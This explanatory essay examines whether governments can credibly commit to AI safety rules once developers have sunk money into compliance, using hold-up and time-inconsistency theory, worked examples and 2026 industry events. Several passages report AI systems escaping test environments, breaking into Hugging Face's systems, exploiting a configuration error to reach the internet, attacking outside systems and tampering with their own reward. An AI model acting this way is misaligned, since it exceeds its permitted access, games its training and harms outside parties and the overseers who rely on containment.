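# Can governments credibly commit to AI rules once developers have paid for safety?

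## What does it mean for a promise of AI rules to be credible?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often announce rules well before they take effect. Companies then have to decide how much to spend on complying with a rule that may be changed or dropped before it starts. A government's promise is credible to the extent that these companies expect the government to keep it. Most of the theory comes from economists, who have studied the same problem since the 1970s in monetary policy, taxation, patents and utility regulation. Their two most relevant ideas are time inconsistency, which concerns the government that makes a promise, and hold-up, which concerns the company that relies on it.

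Suppose a government announces that, starting in two years, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) may release only models that pass a strict safety test. To pass, a developer might need, for example, a team that probes models for dangerous abilities and secure facilities to keep the models in. Building these will take most of the two years, so the developer must decide today whether to start, before it can see whether the government will keep its promise.

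Some invented figures make the choice easier to follow. Suppose the work costs 100 million dollars. If the government keeps the rule, the developer can sell its model from the first day while unprepared rivals cannot, and the work brings in 250 million dollars that the developer would not otherwise have earned. If the government drops the rule, everyone may sell, and the work brings in only 50 million, from customers who would pay extra for a safer model anyway. Let $p$ be the probability, in the developer's eyes, that the government keeps the rule. For a developer that looks only at expected profit, investing pays if

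$$250p + 50(1-p) > 100,$$

that is, if $p$ is above 25 percent. This threshold is the developer's required belief, the lowest probability of the rule being kept at which the investment is worthwhile. If the work cost 200 million dollars instead, the required belief would be 75 percent. So the same announcement can be believable enough for cheap precautions and far from believable enough for expensive ones.

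A commitment is a promise about future conduct that the promiser cannot break, or cannot break without losing something. A contract that obliges the government to pay compensation may meet this definition, but a minister's speech does not. Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that makes a promise harder to break or increases the loss from breaking it. One such device is a bond, something of value that the government loses only if it breaks its word. An up-front concession differs from a bond because the government visibly gives something up at the start, hoping that developers will then believe its later promise.

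### Sunk money and hold-up

The developer's 100 million dollars is a sunk investment to the extent that the developer cannot recover the money or put what it bought to another use of similar value. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the risk to an investor with the example of a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press itself. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere, and a second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to a little over $3,500, and the owner will go on printing because there is no better offer. The owner then loses almost $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher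 in the area, the loss could reach $3,000 a day, the difference between the $4,000 the installed press earns after running costs and the $1,000 it would be worth elsewhere.

Hold-up occurs when one party changes the terms after the other has made a sunk investment, and so takes part of the return. It also deters other investors who see it coming, so worthwhile investments do not happen. Pei and Vairo (2022) explain in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* that a supplier may be reluctant to adopt a new technology he knows would save more than it costs if he expects his clients to offer low prices afterwards and take the gains. Klein and colleagues add that investors will prefer less specialised equipment to avoid being locked in, and remark in a note that the relevance to private investment in countries with "opportunistic" governments is painfully obvious.

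A regulator can change the terms after a company has invested. In *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, Blackmon and Zeckhauser consider a regulated utility that has made an irreversible capital investment. The regulator can then appropriate that investment, for instance by holding prices too low to repay the capital. They conclude that even a regulator loyal only to consumers does better to commit itself to repaying investors. The same reasoning should apply to a government that cares only about the public's safety, provided it needs the developers' spending.

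### Tightening and loosening

Our developer has two things to fear. One is tightening, in which the government adds to the rule's requirements after developers have complied. Suppose that shortly before release the government adds requirements that cost a further 200 million dollars. The developer pays, because withdrawing would mean forgoing 250 million. Counting the original 100 million, it ends up 50 million worse off than if it had never begun. The press owner is in much the same position. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a version from the oil industry, when some people proposed to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. The proposers argued, correctly, that such a tax could not affect investments already made. But companies deciding whether to look for new oil would expect the same treatment later, and would invest less.

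The other fear is that the government will loosen a rule by repealing, delaying or narrowing it, or by no longer enforcing it. The government asks for nothing more and the developer keeps everything it built, but it loses its advantage over rivals that built nothing. With the figures above, the work brings in 50 million dollars instead of 250 million, so the developer again loses 50 million. The closest parallel in Kydland and Prescott is the patent. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, because competition would make it cheaper. But an inventor who expected that policy would have had much less reason to do the research. In both cases, the investor's return goes to competitors and customers rather than to the government.

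Loosening is the main concern here because a developer that expects a softer test has a reason to wait before starting safety work. If it expects a harder test, it may still have good reason to start now, since much of the work will probably count towards that test, unless the government switches to a different kind of test. Loosening may also be welcome to a developer that has spent little on safety, or one for which compliance has high yearly costs. The developers that lose from it are therefore mainly those that acted on the government's promise.

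### Why a well-meaning government may break its word

It would be natural to blame broken promises on dishonest or short-sighted politicians. Kydland and Prescott, two economists writing about the methods by which governments plan economic policy, argued that the trouble goes deeper. A government that chooses the best policy at every moment, given the situation it then faces, can end up with worse results than a government that follows a fixed rule. They claimed this would hold even if everyone agreed on the goals and policymakers knew the size and timing of every effect of their actions. Their example of a flood plain shows how:

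1. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses on the plain. If houses do stand there, however, it is better to protect them with dams and levees, expensive as these are, than to let them flood.
2. The government announces that it will not build any flood protection. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else.
3. People look ahead. They know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building levees to watching the houses flood.
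4. So they build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

The government made the best available choice at every step but still ended up with the result it wanted to avoid. A developer that skips the safety work is like the family that builds on the flood plain, because it bets that the government will not carry out an unpleasant threat when the time comes. The developer that did the work is like a family that paid more for a plot on the hill. Kydland and Prescott point out that a law against building on the flood plain would have prevented the whole sequence.

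The general argument needs only two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies now and later, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what private parties do now and later. In the AI case, $\pi_2$ is how strict the rule turns out to be and $x_1$ is how much developers spend today. Society's welfare is $S(x_1, x_2, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. Today's spending depends on present and expected future policy, $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and later behaviour depends on both policies and on what went before, $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. When the later date arrives, the spending has already happened, and the government sets the strictness of the rule so that

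$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A government choosing its whole plan at the start would include one more term:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

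The extra term measures how far the prospect of a stricter rule raises spending today, multiplied by what that spending is worth to society. If both factors are positive, as a government that wants more safety spending must believe, then the first two terms add up to less than zero at the strictness that was best to promise. In plain words, the government will gain by easing the rule a little once the developers have spent their money. This is time inconsistency: the plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best for the government when the time comes to carry it out. (Kydland and Prescott's own vocabulary can mislead here, since they call a policy "consistent" when it is the best choice at each date, which is exactly the policy that gives in to the temptation.)

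The problem disappears if the extra term is zero, which happens when developers ignore future policy or when their spending benefits no one else. The term may also be too small to matter. If a government can only keep the rule or scrap it, and keeping dangerous models off the market is worth the delay in its own right, the government will keep the rule even if nothing binds it to do so.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that even a perfectly benevolent government has an incentive to mislead people about its future policy when two conditions hold. Expectations about that policy must affect what private parties do now, and what they do now must affect other people. Safety spending appears to meet both conditions, since much of the protection it buys goes to people outside the company. Deceiving companies about future policy would draw out spending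 that benefits everyone, but rational companies are not deceived, so they do not spend. Stokey concedes that the harmony of interests in such models is partly an illusion, because each household cares about its own welfare and the households do not act as a team. The conflict of interests between competing developers and the public is even clearer, so a broken promise about AI rules would be less paradoxical than the one that made the 1977 paper famous.

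How much of that paper has lasted is disputed. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) argues that the earlier paper overstated its case by treating credibility as unattainable for policymakers who adjust policy to events. It says that later economists revised this claim after the success of the Taylor rule, a 1993 formula for how a central bank should respond to economic conditions. This criticism concerns managing inflation and the business cycle, and it does not refute the two-period argument. But it is a good reason to read that argument as identifying a temptation that some governments will resist.

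The government in Kydland and Prescott's model has steady preferences and perfect self-control, but it still breaks its promise because people have already acted on it. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, distinguishes this kind of inconsistency, which arises between a government and the public, from the kind that arises within one person, who plans to resist a pleasure next month and gives in when the time comes. In Baddeley's own model, which combines the two problems, policymakers who also overvalue the present can sustain a narrower range of inflation targets, so weak will can make the problem worse even though it isn't the source.

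### Three reasons for a broken promise

When a government drops a safety test after two years, outsiders may not be able to see why. Its incentives may have changed once developers had invested, a different government may have taken office, or new information may have arrived. Only the first is time inconsistency in the strict sense.

A new government may have different priorities. The ministers who announced the test might have kept it, but their successors care more about fast releases. Stokey models a country in which far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. The possibility of a short-sighted government harms private behaviour even while a far-sighted one is in power, and the far-sighted one has to distort its own policies to compensate. If short-sighted governments are likely enough, a simple rule that is hard to change can do better than leaving each government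 free to choose, because it restrains short-sighted governments a good deal and far-sighted ones only mildly. Stokey also suspects that many of the worst policy mistakes come from incompetence or special-interest pressure rather than classic time inconsistency. This judgement rests on only a few historical examples, but developers who have to plan across an election would be unwise to ignore it.

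New information is harder to classify. Researchers may discover during the two years that the test measures the wrong thing, or that the models are less dangerous than people feared. A completely trustworthy government might then drop the test. Doing so need not break its promise, because a promise can contain conditions. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that a rule can prescribe the same action in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") or set out in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. If the government had announced which findings would end the test when it announced the test itself, it would keep its word by dropping the test once those findings appeared. The developer would still have lost money, though it could have planned for that risk.

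The developer's estimate of $p$ depends on all of these risks. Suppose the developer gives the rule an 80 percent chance of surviving the government's own temptation, a 70 percent chance of surviving the next election and a 90 percent chance of surviving new research, and treats the three as independent. The rule then has about a 50 percent chance of lasting. Removing the temptation would raise that only to 63 percent. That is enough to justify the work that costs 100 million dollars, but still too little to justify the work that costs 200 million.

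Even after a government changes a rule, the developer may not be able to tell why. In Klein and colleagues' example, a publisher taking advantage of a press owner might claim that the newspaper business is depressed and that he cannot continue on the old terms. A government that wants to loosen a rule because the safety work is already done can likewise cite new research, some of which may be sound.

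## Which safety investments can developers not take back?

The developer in the example spent 100 million dollars before it knew whether the government would keep its rule, and we assumed all of that money was sunk. In practice, some safety spending buys things a company would want anyway, and some covers recurring expenses that the company can stop paying next month. The hold-up argument fits well only where the company can't recover the money and what it bought has little use without the rule.

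A company cannot recover what it has paid for wages and computing time, so in a narrow sense all past spending is sunk. The hold-up problem depends on how much the developer must spend before it knows whether the government will keep the rule, and on how much of the result would still be worth having if the government dropped the rule.

| Investment | What the developer cannot get back | What it can put to another use | What it pays for again |
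|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Engineering work on access controls and isolated networks | Most of it, since it also protects trade secrets and customer data | Upkeep as the company grows and attackers improve |
| Evaluation and monitoring systems | The work of designing and building them | Tools that also work on later models | Computing power for every monitored run, and new tests for new models |
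| Safety research | Time and money spent on experiments | Findings and methods | New studies when models change |
| Audit preparation | Reports written to one rule's format | Records that managers also need | Updated reports and reviews |
| Staff | Wages already paid | People, who can move to other teams | Wages |
| Computing power set aside for safety | Hours already used | Future hours, which can go to training or customers | Hours for each new model |
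| Time lost to a pause | The delay | Repairs and tools made during the pause | Another delay if a later model causes new problems |

### Security, monitoring and tests

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and retired old shared services. It could not resell any of this work, but it had reasons to do it even without a rule, because thieves also want its trade secrets. A developer in this position would therefore lose less from the repeal of a security rule than its spending suggests.

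Anthropic did not publish the cost of ASL-3, an earlier package of safeguards. When it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote only that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". It may not be possible to put a price on protection against the most capable state attackers. In the same announcement, Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls such protection "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community.

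The cost of monitoring is clearer, and most of it recurs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run, though the share varies a good deal between workloads, and it gave no dollar amount. If a rule required such monitoring and the government later dropped the rule, a developer could switch the system off and stop using the extra computing power the next day.

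Safety tests also lose value over time. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it has strengthened its safeguards with every launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some earlier work carries over. For instance, the company checks that its new model, Astra, still resists the tricks that once got round older models' refusals. But it also ran a new round of attacks on Astra, and by 22 September it had updated and rerun some of the tests of Astra's behaviour, according to the changelog of the model's safety report (OpenAI, 2026).

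Anthropic had a similar experience with its reviews of training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It rebuilt the review process, found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic added more pre-release tests because the existing ones had not revealed the risk of such serious misbehaviour. It also expects monitoring to become harder as models advance. The money a developer spends to comply with a testing rule today therefore covers only part of the cost of complying next year.

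### Research and audit preparation

Developers cannot recover what they spend on research, but a government cannot easily make the results worthless. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model would attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward to score well. That finding can guide the training of later models whether or not any rule survives. Because Anthropic published it, rivals can use it too, so the company had already given up some of the advantage it might have lost under looser rules. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a research budget in describing this work.

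Audit preparation depends much more on the wording of a particular rule. An orderly record of who approved which training run may help managers even without the rule, but a report in a format that only one regulator wants has little other use. Much of this work also recurs. Anthropic plans to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review them. It gave no cost figure for these reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*). If the duty disappeared, a company would lose its latest round of paperwork but save the cost of the next.

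### Staff and computing power

Developers can reverse staff transfers more easily than physical construction. In its April effort, Anthropic transferred roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer alongside pauses that followed incidents disclosed in July, but Anthropic says the transfer began months before those incidents became public.

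Most of the engineers Anthropic moved to safety work returned within a few months. If the company had moved them to satisfy a government rule, and the government had dropped the rule in May, it could have sent them back early. It would have lost the features they might have built during several weeks of safety work. Specialists are probably harder to redeploy, since a company that lets a safety team go may struggle to rebuild it.

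Developers can redirect computing power from safety to other work until they use it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but gives no separate figure for safety. It also cites a New York Times tally of agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to 807 billion dollars over the coming decade, some of them conditional. A developer cannot easily leave contracts like these, but they do not tie the capacity to safety, so the developer can switch chips from running safety tests to serving customers.

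One published estimate covers safety spending that a developer cannot recover. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of what Anthropic, a different company, spent on computing and infrastructure in half a year. The estimate leaves out wages and delays, which may have cost far more.

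### Time lost to a pause

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

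Anthropic's interruptions were more scattered. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. After the July disclosures it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and temporarily stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

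A developer that pauses training for two weeks cannot recover the time, although it may keep the work its staff did during the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests during the September pause uncovered an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions, so some of the benefit went to people with no connection to OpenAI.

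How much a developer loses by delaying is unknown. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The loss depends largely on what competitors do in the meantime. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a company that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a proposal for an industry body under government supervision, similarly argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for the next model. Neither work measures these losses, and pauses of a few weeks cannot show how much a company would lose in a year-long pause.

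The companies began these pauses themselves after finding problems, and no government had promised them anything in return. But the pauses do show that a developer can decide each week whether to keep waiting. If a government required every developer to pause and then excused some of them, those still waiting could resume at once, but they could not recover the weeks they had lost while the excused developers worked.

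### Written policies are easier to take back

Developers also promise to spend on safety, which is easy to confuse with actual spending. Many large developers publish a safety framework that explains how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of these frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Only seven developers had at least two labelled versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from those seven.

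For each commitment in an older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or relocated it to another document or to a list of recommendations. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how strongly the text binds the company. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the doubling and the dates. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. (The paper's breakdown by version adds up to 307.)

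Zhu counted commitments as weakened even if they also became stronger in another respect; without these, that proportion falls to 70 percent. Both figures leave out 173 commitments that developers added. If these count as material changes too, the 230 make up slightly less than half of the total. Claude models did much of the coding, although their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study, and no second person coded the texts independently. Two other Claude models found a similar predominance of weakening in a sample of fifty commitments. It seems fairly safe to say that developers loosened existing commitments more often than they tightened them, but the exact share is less certain.

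Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, weakened the most commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 removed that pledge. By Zhu's count, the revision weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. The additions included a public safety roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls nonbinding. The company revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

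Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its promise to pause. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find it very hard to meet the strictest requirements. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Eight months later Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The prospectus discloses that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so the company evidently still pauses when it sees a reason to, even though it no longer promises to do so.

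Zhu counted changes to written commitments, which don't measure spending. A company can delete a commitment at almost no cost while its safety budget rises, or keep the commitment and cut the budget. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February and moved the 150 engineers to security and related work in April. It also kept improving the ASL-3 safeguards it had built under the old policy. A regulator that wants to know whether developers are relying on its promise would learn more from their staffing and computing budgets than from their frameworks, though California and the European Union now attach legal duties to the frameworks.

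### What the mix means for a government's promise

Take the version of the safety work that costs 200 million dollars, for which the required belief was 75 percent when the developer had to pay everything in advance. Now suppose that only 50 million goes into building things, and that the other 150 million pays for monitoring and staff after the government has kept or dropped the rule. If the government keeps it, the developer pays the 150 million and earns 250 million. If the government drops it, the developer stops, because it would not spend another 150 million to earn 50 million from customers who want a safer model. Starting the work therefore pays if

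$$(250-150)p > 50,$$

that is, if $p$ is above 50 percent. The total bill for full compliance is the same, but the government's promise does not have to be nearly as believable. A broken promise would also cost the developer 50 million dollars instead of 150 million.

The split in this example is invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a real one. But whatever the exact figures, a developer is more exposed to hold-up the more it must build in advance for one particular rule. A rule that requires special facilities or a long pause before release therefore needs a firmer promise from the government than one that requires monitoring while a model is in use.

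The public, by contrast, tends to benefit when safety investments are hard to undo. If a government loosens a rule after developers have rebuilt their networks, much of the protection stays in place for a while, because removing it would save little. If the rule instead requires ongoing spending, developers can switch off the monitors and move the engineers back to products within weeks of its being loosened. A developer that doubts the government's word has reason to prefer safety measures it can easily stop, just as the investors in Klein and colleagues' account prefer less specialised equipment. It may then comply fully with the rule and still leave the public with very little protection once the rule is gone.

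## When does a government have reason to loosen a rule after developers have invested?

When a government reconsiders a rule, developers have already spent their money, and no decision will recover it. A government that cares about the public will weigh the harm the strict rule still prevents against the benefit it still delays. Safety spending can change both amounts, and it can weaken or strengthen the case for the rule depending on what the developers bought.

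Take the example of a safety test that models must pass before release. Suppose the government can keep the strict test or replace it with a loose one, and that the strict test delays useful products at a cost to the public of 3 billion dollars. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Suppose first that developers can spend their money on secure networks, which make dangerous models harder to steal. Without secure networks, the public can expect 10 billion dollars of harm under the loose test and 5 billion under the strict one. The strict test also causes delay, which costs the public another 3 billion. That brings its total to 8 billion, so the government does better to keep the strict test. With secure networks, the expected harm falls to 4 billion under the loose test and 2 billion under the strict one. Delay raises the strict test's total to 5 billion, so the government does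 better to loosen it.

Now suppose the developers' spending also pays for faster tests, which cut the cost of delay from 3 billion dollars to 1 billion. The strict test then costs the public 3 billion in total, less than the 4 billion under the loose test, so the government keeps the strict test.

The result is different if nobody can yet reliably tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. A strict rule then catches few dangerous models, so it reduces harm only from $10 billion to $8 billion, which does not justify $3 billion in delay. If developers pay for reliable tests, harm is $8 billion under a loose rule, because developers can ignore a bad result, and $2 billion under a strict one. That $6 billion reduction exceeds the costs of delay, so the strict rule is worth keeping only if developers have invested.

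The table gives the total cost to the public, harm plus delay, in billions of dollars.

| What developers can buy | Loose rule, no investment | Strict rule, no investment | Loose rule, after investment | Strict rule, after investment | Choice after investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure networks | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | Loosen |
| Secure networks and faster tests | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Keep |
| Reliable tests | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 | Keep |

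More generally, let $B$ be the harm that a strict rule prevents and $D$ the cost of the delay it causes. Let the subscript 0 stand for the situation before developers invest and 1 for the situation afterwards. Investment gives the government a reason to loosen a rule it would otherwise have kept when

$$B_0 > D_0 \quad \text{but} \quad B_1 < D_1.$$

Secure networks reduce $B$ from 5 to 2, below $D$, which stays at 3, so the government is tempted to loosen the rule. Faster tests remove that temptation by lowering $D$ to 1, and reliable tests raise $B$ from 2 to 6. The main question about any safety investment is therefore whether it replaces the rule or makes the rule more effective and less burdensome. The patent in Kydland and Prescott's paper is an extreme case of replacement, since the invention already exists.

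One developer's investment is unlikely to give the government reason to loosen the rule. If harm falls in proportion to the share $x$ of the industry that has secured its networks, the strict test prevents $5 - 3x$ billion dollars of harm. That exceeds the 3 billion dollar cost of delay until two-thirds of the industry has invested, so the government has the least reason to loosen the rule while most developers are unprepared for it. If most of the danger instead comes from the least careful developer, the government should keep the rule until that developer has invested too.

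Real safety spending can do several of these things at once. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, using an international ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power as his model. If governments trust the devices that monitor AI chips, they can forbid dangerous training while people keep using existing systems. Otherwise, they may have to demand to see everything that runs on the chips or, as a last resort, disconnect them, which would throw away the economic benefits of existing AI. Money spent on monitoring would therefore make such a ban easier to check and cheaper to keep, although Barnett writes that the technology still has to advance beyond prototypes.

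A rule that depends on investment can also fail because companies do not invest. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives the example of California, which adopted requirements for zero-emission vehicles in 1990 and then delayed them several times because few such vehicles were commercially feasible. An AI rule that depends on reliable tests could fail in the same way. A developer that had built the tests on its own would then lose the return on its investment because its rivals had not invested.

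### When loosening does damage

A government can sometimes loosen a rule without doing harm. Suppose the secure networks stay secure, the developers have earned back what they spent, and officials have counted all the harm. If replacing the strict test with a loose one then saves the public a billion dollars, it would be strange to keep the strict one only because the government announced it.

The calculation changes if the protection needs upkeep. Secure networks reduced harm under the loose test by 6 billion dollars, from 10 billion to 4 billion. Let $\lambda$ be the share of that protection that lapses once developers no longer have to maintain it. Loosening then makes the public worse off if

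$$4 + 6\lambda > 5,$$

that is, if more than a sixth of the protection lapses. This is not a high bar, given how much of the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic consists of running monitors and writing new tests for new models. A government that understands this has a good reason to keep the rule. But a government that looks only at the first few months, when the networks are still in good order, may think that loosening has cost nothing.

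A government that wrongly loosens a rule may also be unable to correct the mistake. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how easily they could reverse them, and rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Once people have copied the weights, restoring the strict test will not bring them back. He adds that nobody knows in advance where such points of no return lie, so he recommends acting early. These ratings are his own judgements, and he doesn't estimate how likely each event is. Still, a delayed product can usually come out later, so excessive strictness is easier to correct.

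The return that developers lose is a smaller problem for the public at first, because much of it goes to their competitors and customers. The larger harm comes with the next rule, if developers refuse to prepare for it. Loosening this test might save the government $1 billion, but the next one would then cost the public $8 billion instead of $5 billion.

Officials may also loosen a rule because they undervalue the harm it prevents. The strict rule prevents 2 billion dollars of harm at a cost of 1 billion with faster tests, and 6 billion at a cost of 3 billion with reliable tests. In both cases the harm prevented is twice the cost, so officials who count less than half of the harm will loosen a rule that the public would want to keep.

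Politicians may be prone to this error. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, Callander (2025) argues that they can safely ignore voters who are unaware of an issue or would not change their vote over it. Most people fit that description fairly well when the issue is a safety test, at least until something goes wrong. Regulators, on the other hand, may be too cautious. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) assume that a regulator fears harm more than companies do, because harm falls mainly on society and a bad outcome can end a regulator's career. If both are right, the pressure to loosen will come more from elected politicians than from the agency that runs the test.

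### Why good behaviour can weaken oversight

A rule can remain unchanged while its enforcers stop making an effort. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this in a proposed system called a regulatory market. The government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that the companies meet those targets. The government also pays the regulators, and the system's effect depends on what it pays them for.

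In the model, a private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality regulator loses 1 before any government payment and, in the paper's main example, detects an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. A low-quality regulator breaks even and detects nothing. AI companies see the regulator's choice before they make their own. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when they face a high-quality regulator. An unsafe company develops its system faster but risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches it slows it down.

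Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying regulators. A bounty pays them only when they catch an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays them all the time, but the government takes the money back if it discovers they missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, the paper's formulas give a regulator the following profits.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
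|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At these values, the bounty does not cover the cost of good oversight even when every company is unsafe. A larger bounty would not solve the problem for long. Regulators would improve their tools and companies would respond by behaving safely, but the regulators would then have nobody to catch. They would stop investing, and companies would behave unsafely again. Bova and colleagues compare the result with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, which overlooked new risks. They warn that regulators in this position give only a false impression of safety.

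The vigilant incentive works better because it pays for deterrence. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a high-quality regulator, which is 1 here. With a payment of 1.2, a high-quality regulator earns 0.2 and a low-quality one earns nothing when companies adjust their behaviour to the regulator's quality. However, when companies are always safe, a low-quality regulator has nothing to miss, so it keeps the full 1.2 and earns more than a high-quality one. In the simulations, regulators sometimes become complacent for this reason, and unsafe companies return.

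In this model, the private regulators cut back while the government pays as promised. In practice, a finance ministry might ask why it is paying for inspectors who have caught nobody in five years. Bova and colleagues' answer is that a deterrent needs funding even when nobody is misbehaving. But the model does not explain why a government would accept that answer every year. Bova and colleagues also consider a government that regulates companies directly. It deters unsafe behaviour more fully than the private market does, but it also punishes companies when society would prefer them to take risks. This regulator never becomes complacent, but only because the model fixes the government's effort at a high level.

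The results come from simulated populations of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that imitate their more successful peers. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies may be more forward-looking than this, but the basic warning does not seem to depend much on such details. In the model, safe behaviour is entirely an ongoing effort, which a company can abandon as soon as oversight weakens. All of the protection then lapses, so a good safety record is a particularly poor reason to relax the rule in this situation.

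### The industry becomes harder to resist

Even officials who value the harm correctly may lose the power to act on it. Callander describes AI regulation as a race. Policymakers have to let the industry grow to find out which rules it needs, because people learn much of what a new technology does to society only by using it. Meanwhile, the industry turns its growing wealth into political power. Callander treats a government's ability to reverse the adoption of AI as something that declines as the industry grows, whereas some economic models assume that a government either can or cannot reverse it.

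In Callander's account, an interest group's power depends on how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, how sympathetic the public is to its message, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live in places that decide elections. A very profitable industry with few employees may therefore have less influence than its market value suggests. But money can do much to make up for having few employees. The cryptocurrency industry, for example, became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

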